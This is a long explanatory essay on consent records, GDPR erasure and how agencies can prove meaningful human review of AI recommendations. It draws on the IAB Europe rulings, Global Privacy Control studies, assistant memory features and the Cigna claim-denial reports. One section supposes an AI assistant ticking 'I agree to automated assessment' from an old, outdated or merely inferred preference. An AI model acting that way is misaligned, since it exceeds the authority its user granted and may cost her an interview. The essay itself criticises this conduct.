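A consent record can itself fall under data protection law. In February 2022, the Belgian data protection authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 over the TCF and gave it two months to submit a plan to comply with the law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the authority found fault with the legal basis for processing data under the TCF, how specifically users were told what would happen to their data, and users' ability to exercise their rights. IAB Europe appealed, arguing among other things that it only offered a standard and had no access to the data.

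On appeal, the Brussels Market Court referred two questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which in March 2024 answered both largely as the Belgian authority had hoped. Hogan Lovells' *EU digital advertising* explains that the Court of Justice held that a consent string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection. The court also held that IAB Europe was a joint controller, meaning it shared legal responsibility for recording people's preferences in the strings, even though it didn't collect or store them. IAB Europe was not responsible for how advertisers later used the data unless it also helped determine those uses.

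The Market Court ruled on 14 May 2025, and the parties disagree about who won. IAB Europe (2025) announced that the court had annulled the Belgian DPA's decision and confirmed that IAB Europe's role was limited. Debusseré and Roex, who represented the complainants, insist in *Facts about the Brussels Court of Appeal judgement of 14 May 2025* that the court did not annul the decision. The DPA's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025) states that the court annulled the decision for procedural reasons but endorsed the DPA's reasoning and confirmed the fine.

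The authority's account seems the fairest. In the passages that Debusseré and Roex translate, the court annulled the decision only to the extent of certain defects, mainly that the authority hadn't properly explained why the strings were personal data. The court then supplied the missing reasons and reached the same conclusion. IAB Europe did win one substantive point. The court rejected the finding that it was responsible for processing that takes place entirely within OpenRTB, the separate protocol through which advertisers bid for space. But the court also held that IAB Europe had no legal basis for its own processing of the strings and had failed to inform people about it.

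Designers of consent layers should probably draw two lessons from these rulings. First, a record of what someone agreed to can be personal data, so whoever keeps it needs a legal basis and may have to erase it. This is awkward for LLMConsent, because Mitra wants a permanent record on a blockchain and each token includes its owner's wallet address. Second, an organisation that writes rules and enforces them on its members may share responsibility for the records even if it never sees one. A group that only publishes a specification is less likely to be responsible, since the Market Court stressed that IAB Europe could enforce its rules and that its members had to follow them.

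### One refusal for every website

Defenders of machine-readable consent can accept much of this evidence and blame the banners. DataPal, a company that works on such tools, argues in its post *Traffic Lights for the Age of AI* that people should state their preferences once and have every service respect them automatically, instead of clicking "Accept All" hundreds of times a year. The post gives no figures to show that this would happen.

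The best-tested version is Global Privacy Control (GPC), a browser setting that adds a short signal to every web page request, telling the site not to sell or share the visitor's data. Every major browser adopted an earlier signal, Do Not Track, which dates from 2009, but websites could lawfully ignore it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, attributes GPC's greater success to legal force and cites California's 2022 settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora over ignored signals. By November 2025, according to *Technical Report* (2025), businesses had to respect GPC in California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey.

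In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) tested whether websites record the opt-out signal that browsers send through Global Privacy Control (GPC). In late 2025 they visited 7,896 popular websites from California, with and without the signal. American sites use consent strings similar to those of the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF). Of 1,092 sites with the newest kind of string, 515 (47%) recorded an opt-out when the browser sent GPC. Other researchers had found 15% in April 2024, though with a different sample.

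Much of the information never reached advertisers. In the visits without an opt-out, 83% of advertisers never received either of the two kinds of consent string that Aziz and Wilson looked for. Advertisers' scripts can also read the signals directly, but only 176 advertisers had scripts that ever did, and another 401 had scripts that never did. When Aziz and Wilson opted out, 57% to 64% of sites, depending on the method, loaded fewer tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit), but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. Some of the remaining tracking may have been legal, because California lets sites share data with service providers under contract, and those contracts are private.

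Aziz and Wilson found that opting out through a site's own consent tool worked better than GPC, so someone who wanted the strongest protection in 2025 still had to answer the prompts. They didn't measure whether people with GPC see fewer prompts.

Universal signals can also replace other ways of refusing. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) followed about 25,000 sites for a year, during which California's rules changed. By November 2023, 2,987 sites offered some way to opt out and 814 honoured Global Privacy Control (GPC). On 340 sites, GPC was the only way to opt out, so visitors whose browsers didn't support it could not do so. Most sites that removed their opt-out links during the year did not replace them with anything.

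Still, the defenders have a good argument that a browser can refuse on a person's behalf much more safely than it can consent. A blanket refusal is effective even if she doesn't know which companies want her data or why, whereas consent has to be specific and informed, and she can hardly be informed about a company she has never heard of.

The applicant could use a similar signal to refuse AI screening on every job site, and the employer's records would then include her refusal. An employer could quietly discard every application that came with a refusal. California's privacy law forbids businesses to retaliate against job applicants for exercising their rights under it. To enforce that rule, a regulator would have to compare the interview rates of applicants who refused and applicants who agreed, which it can do only if employers keep records of both.

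## Context and memory layers: what was known and what is kept

Even if the agency can prove that its caseworker approved the refusal of case 4471, the claimant still doesn't know what the caseworker had in front of her when she approved it. A context layer could provide this information if it recorded the circumstances of the decision, which Phiri (2026) calls the "decision context" in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum. The term "context layer" can also mean a store of personal preferences, which could not provide this information. LF Decentralized Trust's *Introducing PDP-Connect* uses the term in this second sense when it calls personal data "AI's context layer".

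"Decision record" is a clearer name for the context layer, and "preference store" is a clearer name for the memory layer. The preference store matters when an AI agent acts for someone and treats something stored there as that person's permission.

### What a decision record would contain

For case 4471, a useful decision record would have at least five items:

| Item | Possible entry | What the claimant could learn |
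|---|---|---|
| AI output and version | "Refuse", score 31, model 3.2 | What the system recommended, even if the agency has since replaced the model |
| Evidence displayed | Application form and a summary, with the doctor's letter two menus away | Whether the medical evidence was on the screen |
| Alternatives offered | "Approve" and "Escalate", but no "Award" | Whether the caseworker could choose another outcome |
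| Reviewer's authority | May refuse alone, but needs a manager's agreement to award | Whether she had the power to disagree |
| Reversibility | Letter leaves at 17:00 | Whether she could still change the decision |

Phiri gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to show that the clinician overrode the recommendation, but not which model version made it or what the clinician saw. Phiri believes this is common but gives no figures, and has a trademarked framework for such records to promote.

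In a reply to the post, Royce Priem argues that no later documentation can reconstruct what the clinician saw or whether intervention was possible. That is a little too strong, because an agency that kept its old software and the claimant's file as it stood that morning could recreate the screen. But software changes and files grow, so saving the details at the time is safer and probably cheaper.

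Who fills in the record also matters. Remy Wehrung, the cryptographer who suggested tying signatures to physical gestures, expects AI monitoring agents to capture most of the context automatically. Another participant, Mototsugu Shiraki, replies that a monitor can't supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them. Both seem right. Software can log the model version and the time more reliably than a busy caseworker can, but it has no access to her reasons for agreeing.

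*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, notes that formats in development for recording agents' actions reserve a place for the human's authorisation, such as a field for the approver's authority. The field helps only if the entry is informative. If the agency enters "caseworker", the claimant learns a job title but not whether the caseworker could have awarded the payment.

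### Janssen's criterion

Janssen offers a test, in a technical report of July 2026, for whether a record can answer a legal question. It covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene, but not broader ones such as whether a system is fair. A record E answers a question D if some procedure f can always work out the true answer from the record's contents:

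f(E) = the true answer to D

The agency's database row fails this test. Suppose two offices record the same row, "4471, refuse, approve, caseworker's user name, 10:02". In the first, caseworkers can overturn any recommendation, and letters leave at 17:00. In the second, the software posts the letter at 10:00, and the caseworker's approval at 10:02 only files the case. A human could therefore intervene in the first office but not in the second. Any procedure that reads only the row must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one.

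Janssen concludes that a record needs two features. It must assign the events to the legal category that the question is about, which Janssen calls typing. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as who had authority at a given time or which information came from where. For the question about intervention, the agency could proceed as follows:

1. **Assign the events to categories.** The record identifies the output at 10:02 as a recommendation, the posting of the letter at 17:00 as the moment the refusal takes effect, and the "Escalate" button as a way to stop it.
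2. **Relate the caseworker's authority to the time.** The staff register shows that she had the power to stop a refusal at 10:02 that day, and that nobody had withdrawn it.
3. **Work out the window for intervention.** She first saw the recommendation at 10:02, so she had 6 hours and 58 minutes to act.

The answer is then yes, if the window was usable. If the agency left out the categories, a reader couldn't tell whether "Escalate" stopped the letter or only added a comment. If it left out the relation, the register might show that the caseworker had the power to stop refusals at some point in her career, but not whether she had it that morning.

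Janssen's criterion allows "functionally equivalent" records, so these facts don't all have to be in one file. The agency could produce its log, staff register and software settings, as long as it kept each as it stood on the day.

The word "usable" is harder to apply. If two hundred refusals arrived at 10:02, the caseworker had about two minutes for each. The record can supply that figure, but Janssen's criterion excludes evaluative questions such as whether two minutes is enough, so a court would have to decide.

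The criterion is also only a necessary condition, because a record can have both features and still be incomplete or false. If a manager backdates the caseworker's authority in the register, for example, the procedure above will return the wrong answer. Janssen accepts this and says the criterion provides "legibility, not truthfulness".

Janssen has planned an experiment to test the claim. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would get only an action log, another would also get a graph of where information came from, and the third would get a record with both categories and relations. Panel members could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine". If the panel with only the log did as well on the relational questions as the panel with the full record, Janssen would treat the criterion as false or trivial.

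The July version reports no results, and Janssen had not yet recruited the panels. It wouldn't be very surprising if the panel with the full record did better, because it would have the necessary facts. It would be more informative to learn how often experts with a bare log are confidently wrong, since a claimant or a tribunal is likely to make that mistake.

### The Human Context Protocol

The best-developed proposal for a preference store is the Human Context Protocol (HCP). In *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, Shah, South and colleagues object that companies infer people's preferences from their behaviour and keep the results to themselves. Under HCP, people would own their preferences and write them in ordinary language. They would choose which part each AI system may see, and could later revoke its access.

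Suppose a woman writes, "I can't climb stairs. Ask me before you spend more than €100." She then asks a travel assistant to find a hotel. Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes an HCP server with three tools, for defining the structure of the preferences, searching them and updating them. The lab's report on a workshop in March 2026 adds the surrounding controls. Together, they would work roughly like this:

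1. The assistant learns from the server how her preferences are organised.
2. It searches for preferences relevant to hotels.
3. The server checks which categories she has opened to this assistant.
4. A component called the context router selects the minimum that the task needs. The assistant learns that she can't climb stairs, but not why.
5. The server adds the access to an append-only log, which she can inspect.
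6. If she changes her mind about something, the assistant can send an update, which the server also logs.

Each entry would have a source, a date and a level of confidence, and the design would separate what she declared from what a model inferred. These labels are useful, but they don't make an entry true. In an example from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a child's vaccination record has a reassuring source and is marked "confirmed", but it lists a flu dose on 12 October 2026, eight months after the record was last updated on 2 February 2026.

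As with consent records, revocation doesn't automatically apply to copies, such as a note in the assistant's memory that she can't climb stairs. The workshop did not settle how a withdrawal should spread through connected tools and institutions.

HCP is also at an early stage. Shah and colleagues have a working prototype, and the Stanford lab says its project aims to create a reference implementation, a model version for other developers to follow.

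### What current assistants remember

Millions of people already use similar memory features in AI assistants. The table compares HCP's design with two of these features, as described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | HCP (proposed) | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the store | The user | OpenAI, with settings for the user | Anthropic, with settings for the user |
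| How entries get there | The user states them or permits the system to capture them | The user asks, or ChatGPT draws on chats, files and connected apps | The user asks, or Claude saves topics during chats |
| What the user can inspect | Readable entries, with their sources and a log of access | A summary that may omit details, and sources that may not show every factor | A list of topics that she can read, edit or delete |
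| Sensitive subjects | Subject to the same permissions as other entries | May appear if the user shares them | Not saved by default; the user can allow most of them |

This comparison somewhat favors HCP, because HCP is a design and the other two are products that have to work every day. The differences still matter to anyone who wants to use a memory as evidence.

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and Claude's related memory entries also remain. In an older version of Claude's memory, which some organisations still use, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory. The newer version lets users clear old chats without losing these entries, but an entry can then remain after the only evidence of what the user said is gone.

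Changes to memory can also be hard to trace. On Claude's plans for organisations, the audit log doesn't include members' edits to their own memories. This protects employees' privacy, but an employer investigating why an agent sent an email may be unable to tell what the memory contained at the time.

People can move their memories between services, though not in the way HCP proposes. Anthropic recommends that users bring memories to Claude by pasting a prompt into their old assistant, which then writes out what it has stored about them. This text is the old model's account of its memory, and it may lack the date and source of each entry.

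### Can a remembered preference count as consent?

There is a reasonable case for letting assistants act on what they remember. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, points out that people get frustrated when they have to enter the same information repeatedly. Constant prompts may also train people to click without reading. One could therefore argue:

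1. If an assistant knows someone's preferences, it can predict whether she would agree to an action.
2. If the prediction is reliable, asking her wastes time and changes nothing.
3. The assistant may therefore act as though she had agreed.

The first step is already doubtful. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, OpenAI's own measure of how well ChatGPT follows preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, a large improvement that still leaves many failures.

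Better predictions wouldn't make the argument work, though, because predicting that someone would agree is different from getting her agreement. *me.md*, an experimental memory protocol with one star on GitHub, makes the same distinction: "Knowledge of your preferences is not permission to act for you." A waiter may know that a regular customer will order the soup, but he can't charge her for it if she hasn't ordered it.

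Preferences can still fill in the details of a task that someone has authorised. If a woman asks her assistant to book a train to Leeds, it can use her preference for aisle seats without asking again. If it remembers that she likes refundable fares, but these cost €60 more, it is less clear whether it should book one without asking. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memories, warns that a stored preference can silently set the details of an action. How much an assistant may decide without asking should probably depend on how serious a mistake would be for her.

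Janssen's report also covers whether delegated authority was valid when an agent used it. It was valid only if someone had granted the authority, nobody had revoked it, and it covered the action at that moment. For example, suppose the assistant of the applicant for the accounts job fills in the form for her and ticks "I agree to automated assessment of my application" because of something in its memory.

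**An old permission.** Two years ago, the applicant was applying for dozens of temporary jobs and told her assistant, "Just tick the AI screening boxes." She gave permission, but it is unclear whether she meant it for every job she would ever apply for. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for consent between AI agents, requires fresh consent when the other side's policy changes, the agent's capabilities change, or a different human is behind the agent. An assistant could use similar triggers to decide when to ask a person again. The applicant's assistant probably runs on a newer model than it did two years ago, and this employer's terms are new to her, so it should ask again.

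Withdrawals make old permissions harder to track. Suppose a job seeker lets a recruiter's agent use her CV in January, the agent passes that permission to a screening agent, and she revokes it in March. If revocation cascades, both agents lose permission. A memory that reads "shares her CV with recruiters" records neither the withdrawal nor the screening agent's dependence on the recruiter's. *ResidualAuth* (2026) compares an agent that relies on its own limited memory of such events with one that receives an exact ledger of the permissions still in force. Developers can use a ledger without waiting for better memories, because the assistant can look up a permission instead of remembering it.

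**Changed circumstances.** Suppose the old permission did cover all jobs, but the applicant has since been ill and now has an eight-month gap in her CV. She would prefer a person to read the CV, because software might count the gap against her. She never revoked the permission because she had forgotten about it.

Her assistant may learn about the illness and still tick the box. *PACMI* (2026) tests agents on chains of memories in which one supports another, which a later decision then uses. Here the chain might be:

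no gaps in her CV → AI screening is low-risk for her → tick the box

If the assistant corrects only the first entry, it will keep acting on the last. *PACMI* includes 100 constructed cases of this kind, and *STALE* (2026) has 400 synthetic cases in which outdated facts about a user may still influence an agent. Neither set can measure how often this happens to real users, but both cover a risk that a simple recall test would miss.

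If the assistant makes the correction by overwriting the old entry, later investigators can't see what the entry contained when the assistant ticked the box. *PACMI* therefore also includes questions for agents about past states, which an assistant can answer only if it marks old entries as outdated instead of deleting them.

**An inferred preference.** Suppose the applicant has never mentioned AI screening. She often asks for short answers, so the assistant has noted that she values speed. It ticks the box because automated assessment is faster.

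This is the weakest case, because she granted nothing. EU law requires consent to be a clear statement or affirmative act by the person, and an assistant's inference is neither. Inferences are also often poor. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (Language Interaction Lab, 2026) reports a study of 550 real conversations and about 19,000 human judgments, in which models extracted unreliable information about users and selected two to three times too much of it as relevant. People rated the personalised answers no better than generic ones, although AI models acting as judges rated them highly. Using another model to check an assistant's inferences might therefore give false reassurance.

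The employer would see the same ticked box in all three cases. If the assistant could use her signing key, the employer might even have a valid signature. To find out whether she had agreed, an investigator would need the memory entry, its source and its date.

A memory can carry permission if it contains the person's own instruction, the actions it covers, an expiry date and a way to check that she hasn't revoked it. Such an entry is a mandate, even though it is stored in the assistant's memory. If any of these is missing, the assistant should ask her. In *me.md*, an agent that notices something worth remembering can only propose it, and the person decides whether to keep it. An assistant could treat permissions the same way, and ask again only when an important circumstance changes. This would address much of ITIF's complaint about repetition.

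As with browser signals, refusals are safer to automate than permissions. An outdated "ask me before you send anything" makes the applicant answer an unnecessary question, while an outdated "tick the AI screening boxes" may lose her an interview.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

Anyone who expects a dispute would like to keep everything, but the GDPR limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, restricts how long an organisation may keep them in identifiable form, and gives people a right to have them erased in certain circumstances. A complete decision record for case 4471 might contain a picture of the claimant's medical file. It would also show how long the caseworker spent on each screen, and the caseworker has rights over that data too.

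The right to erasure doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation, carry out an official task, or bring or defend a legal claim. The benefits agency can therefore keep the record while an appeal is possible, and the claimant would presumably want it to. It could still keep less data by saving a list of the documents displayed, with a hash of each, instead of a picture of every screen, because the documents are already in her file.

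A preference store is harder to justify keeping. A user who consented to it can withdraw that consent, and finding everything to delete can then be difficult. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT's memory to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. It may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Ding and colleagues, who reviewed 435 works, found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored information than to governing it or giving it up. They warn that information from a deleted record can survive in another record derived from it. For example, a user might delete "back injury" but leave behind "always book ground-floor rooms".

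Successful deletion can also remove evidence that is needed later. If the applicant clears her assistant's memory and then complains that it ticked the box without permission, it may be impossible to check whether she had agreed.

A partial remedy is to keep the content in a store that allows deletion and only a hash in the permanent log. ProjectVRM's *Protocols for MyTerms* (2025) suggests something similar for privacy agreements, with other systems carrying an agreement's identifier or hash instead of its text. Its purpose is to link data to the agreement, but the same arrangement can help with erasure. The company stores the memory entry m with a long random number r, and puts this value in the log:

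c = H(r ‖ m)

Anyone who receives m and r can recompute c and confirm that nobody has altered the entry. To erase the entry, the company deletes both m and r but leaves c in the log.

The random number prevents guessing, as it does in AP2's signed checkouts. Suppose the company left it out and an entry contained only a date of birth and one of 20 medical conditions. A century has about 36,500 dates, so there are

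36,500 × 20 = 730,000

possible entries. An ordinary laptop could hash them all in about a second and find the one that matches. If r is a random 256-bit number that nobody else has, the search becomes hopeless.

France's data protection authority suggested in 2018 that deleting the data and the secret value comes close to erasure, but it did not settle whether this fully satisfies the law. Before the deletion, c is probably personal data, because the company can link it to the user. Even afterwards, a user name or case number beside c in the log could identify her.

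The remedy also weakens the evidence. Once the company has deleted m and r, the hash shows only that some entry existed, and nobody can recover the entry from it. The hash is still useful if someone else has kept copies of both. The agency could send the claimant the decision record for case 4471 and its random number with the refusal letter. She could then prove what the record contained even after the agency had deleted its own copy, and the agency couldn't get rid of an embarrassing record in the name of data minimisation.

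## Whether the person exercised judgment

Even a complete decision record for case 4471 would not show whether the caseworker weighed the doctor's letter and agreed with the system, or pressed "approve" only because the system recommended it.

The difference is in what she would have done with another file. A reviewer exercises judgment if her decision would have been different had the case been different in a way that matters. The comparison has to keep the AI system's recommendation fixed. Otherwise a caseworker who follows every recommendation would qualify, because a more serious doctor's letter might have changed the recommendation and her decision with it. If d(x, a) is her decision when the file contains evidence x and the system recommends a, rubber-stamping means that

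d(x, a) = a for every x

A caseworker exercises judgment if, among the files the system recommends refusing, she would refuse some and not others because of what they contain. Overriding the system at random doesn't count. A caseworker who reads every file but misunderstands the rules still exercises judgment, even if she does it badly.

Nobody can directly observe whether the caseworker exercised judgment in case 4471, since she decided it once, with one file. Most of the available evidence is about how she handles cases in general, and the claimant has to infer from that what probably happened in this one.

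Frequent agreement with the system is weak evidence of rubber-stamping unless one also knows how often the system is right. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right in 95% of cases, perfect reviewers would have agreed with it just as often. The DWP's matching tool is right 87% of the time. If its agents agreed with it in 95 cases out of 100, they would accept at least eight wrong answers.

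### How people review AI output

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that most research contradicts the policies' shared assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms.

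People follow bad advice, as police in London did when they judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. They also reject good advice. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green reports that staff at a child welfare office in Pennsylvania, by contrast, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

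The judges used their own judgment, but according to Green, they usually made the outcome worse. An agency can therefore prove that its caseworkers use judgment without proving that claimants benefit from it.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for tasks in which people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and a caseworker's choice between "approve" and "escalate" is a task of that kind.

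Much depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI system, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving it alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
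| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

By departing from the AI system's answers, people lost a net four right answers per hundred in the hotel review task but gained a net 17 per hundred in the bird task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

Most of these experiments predate current AI models. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published an update restricted to generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

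Neither analysis covers a benefits office. Many participants were crowdworkers or students doing short tasks, with no claimant waiting for the result. Two studies from 2025 used professionals.

The EDPS describes a study by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring or lending. Some saw no recommendations. The others saw recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair system than the unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Someone who weighs each application by what the company wants is using judgment, so this isn't necessarily automation bias. But a rejected applicant could hardly rely on that kind of judgment as a safeguard.

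The other study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the bad advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points on average. The trial was small, and an AI system that was wrong half the time would be unusual. But wrong suggestions lowered the doctors' scores even though they had the training that laws on human oversight call for.

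### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known figures for review outside the laboratory come from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the test or treatment on a doctor's bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor, called a medical director, who can sign the denial.

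According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, it would have been 10,000 hours. Former employees told the reporters that the doctors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. The medical directors received a monthly spreadsheet showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

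An average can hide a lot of variation, and some claims may have received proper attention. But if the figure is right, at most 1% of the claims can have received two minutes or more, because two minutes on every hundredth claim would use up the whole average:

0.01 × 120 seconds = 1.2 seconds

Cigna disputes the account. It told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) complained in a press release that July of an inaccurate portrayal. In a longer statement, it said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after the patient has received treatment, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. It described the software as simple code matching with no algorithms or AI, and said medical directors review the claims that don't match.

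The 94% figure doesn't help much, because the dispute is about what the doctors did with the other 6%. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little here, since a doctor can rubber-stamp a lookup table's output as easily as a neural network's.

Cigna has a better argument in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a proposed class action in California on behalf of all patients whose claims Cigna denied in this way. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It also argues that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that already summarised the medical evidence. On this view, most of the judgment went into writing the policy, and applying it to a claim requires very little more.

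That may be true of many claims, but it also limits what could have changed a doctor's mind. Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. If they saw nothing else, two patients with the same codes but very different medical histories would have received the same decision.

One of the denials concerned a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. His case doesn't show how often Cigna denied justified tests, and few patients would have found out, since Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

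No court has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the claim for denied benefits but let some of the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) links this to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to apply to represent a class. The trial was then scheduled for November 2027.

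### Time, overrides and reasons

Viewing time is much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. An adult reads roughly 250 words a minute, so nobody can read a 500-word doctor's letter in two seconds. But a caseworker can leave the letter open without reading it. If the agency imposes a minimum of two minutes, she can open twenty cases at once and approve them all when the time is up.

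An auditor can catch the cruder ways of faking review time by adding up how long a caseworker had each case open. If the total exceeds the length of her shift, she must have had several cases open at once. Software that records scrolling and clicks makes cheating more work, although a script can imitate scrolling. An experienced caseworker may need only thirty seconds for a claim that lacks a signature, so an office that rewards long viewing times will mostly get slower work.

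The override rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer rejects, seems more promising because an override takes some effort. It depends on three things, however:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × m

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and m is the share of correct recommendations she overrides. The agency wants to know c, but it usually knows only the override rate.

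Suppose two offices each process 16,000 cases and nobody overrides a correct recommendation, so m is zero:

| | Careful reviewer, good system | Careless reviewer, poor system |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 0.625%, or 100 cases | 5%, or 800 cases |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 80%, or 80 cases | 10%, or 80 cases |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 720 |

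Both reviewers have the same override rate, so no target for that rate could tell them apart, even though the careless one lets through 36 times as many errors.

A target would also be easy to game. A caseworker who had to override 0.5% of cases could pick that many at random without reading them. Managers can push the override rate down too. The EDPS reports that Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and unclear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A low override rate there was poor evidence that advisers agreed with the algorithm.

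Written reasons are useful when they refer to something in the file that the AI system's summary left out. A reason like "The letter of 3 March says she can't stand for more than ten minutes, but the form asks about sitting" fits very few cases, unlike "I have considered all the evidence", which fits any. An auditor could test a batch by removing the case numbers and trying to match each reason to its file. If most of the reasons fit most of the files, they aren't evidence that anyone read the files.

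But a language model given the file can pass this test in a few seconds, and the caseworker can paste in its answer. Even if she writes the reason herself, she may have come up with it after deciding to agree with the AI.

Reasons still give other people something to criticise, which viewing times and override rates can't do. In its letter rejecting van Terheyden's first appeal, Cigna explained that his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. This reason was specific to his case, but anyone who read the letter could see that it was a poor one, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without the test.

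### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The caseworker could also record her own decision before the software shows her the recommendation. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that aren't urgent and notes that some hospitals' procedures encourage radiologists to do it. The agency could hash and timestamp her first decision.

If a reviewer records her own answer before she sees the system's recommendation, her agreement with it is stronger evidence that she exercised judgment. If she wrote "refuse" at 10:02 and the software first showed the recommendation at 10:03, the recommendation can't have caused her answer. The agency can also see how often she changes her mind. Suppose she disagrees with the system at first in 100 cases and switches to its answer in 95. She may have learned something from the recommendations, or she may give way whenever the system contradicts her. Someone would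 have to check the cases where she switched to find out which.

The easiest way to cheat is to enter the most common answer every time. If the right decision is "refuse" in 80% of cases, a caseworker who always writes "refuse" is right 80% of the time without opening a file. The agency should therefore check how often she recognises claims that deserve an award, which in this example is never. She could also cheat by asking a chatbot for the answer she is supposed to reach independently, or by finding the recommendation on another screen.

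The method also takes a lot of time, because the caseworker has to work through every file without the AI system's help. An office could limit it to one case in twenty, but the caseworker would know which cases those were because the recommendation would be missing. She could then take care over them and rubber-stamp the other nineteen.

### Planted errors

Planted errors avoid this problem because the reviewer doesn't know which cases are tests. Airports already use them. In Threat Image Projection, software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times, then tells the screener whether she found them. According to the EDPS, this keeps people alert in a job where real threats are rare.

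A benefits agency could take a claim that the system rightly refused, replace the doctor's letter with one that clearly entitles the claimant to the payment, and leave the recommendation at "refuse". This is almost exactly the comparison in the definition of judgment, which changes the case but keeps the recommendation. A caseworker who accepts the refusal both times either didn't read the new letter or didn't understand it.

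Suppose the agency plants 20 such errors among each reviewer's cases and sets the pass mark at 10. If a reviewer catches each error with probability p, independently of the others, her chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to k = 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of 20.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Chance of passing |
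|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0007% |
| 30% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 60% | 87% |
| 80% | 99.9% |

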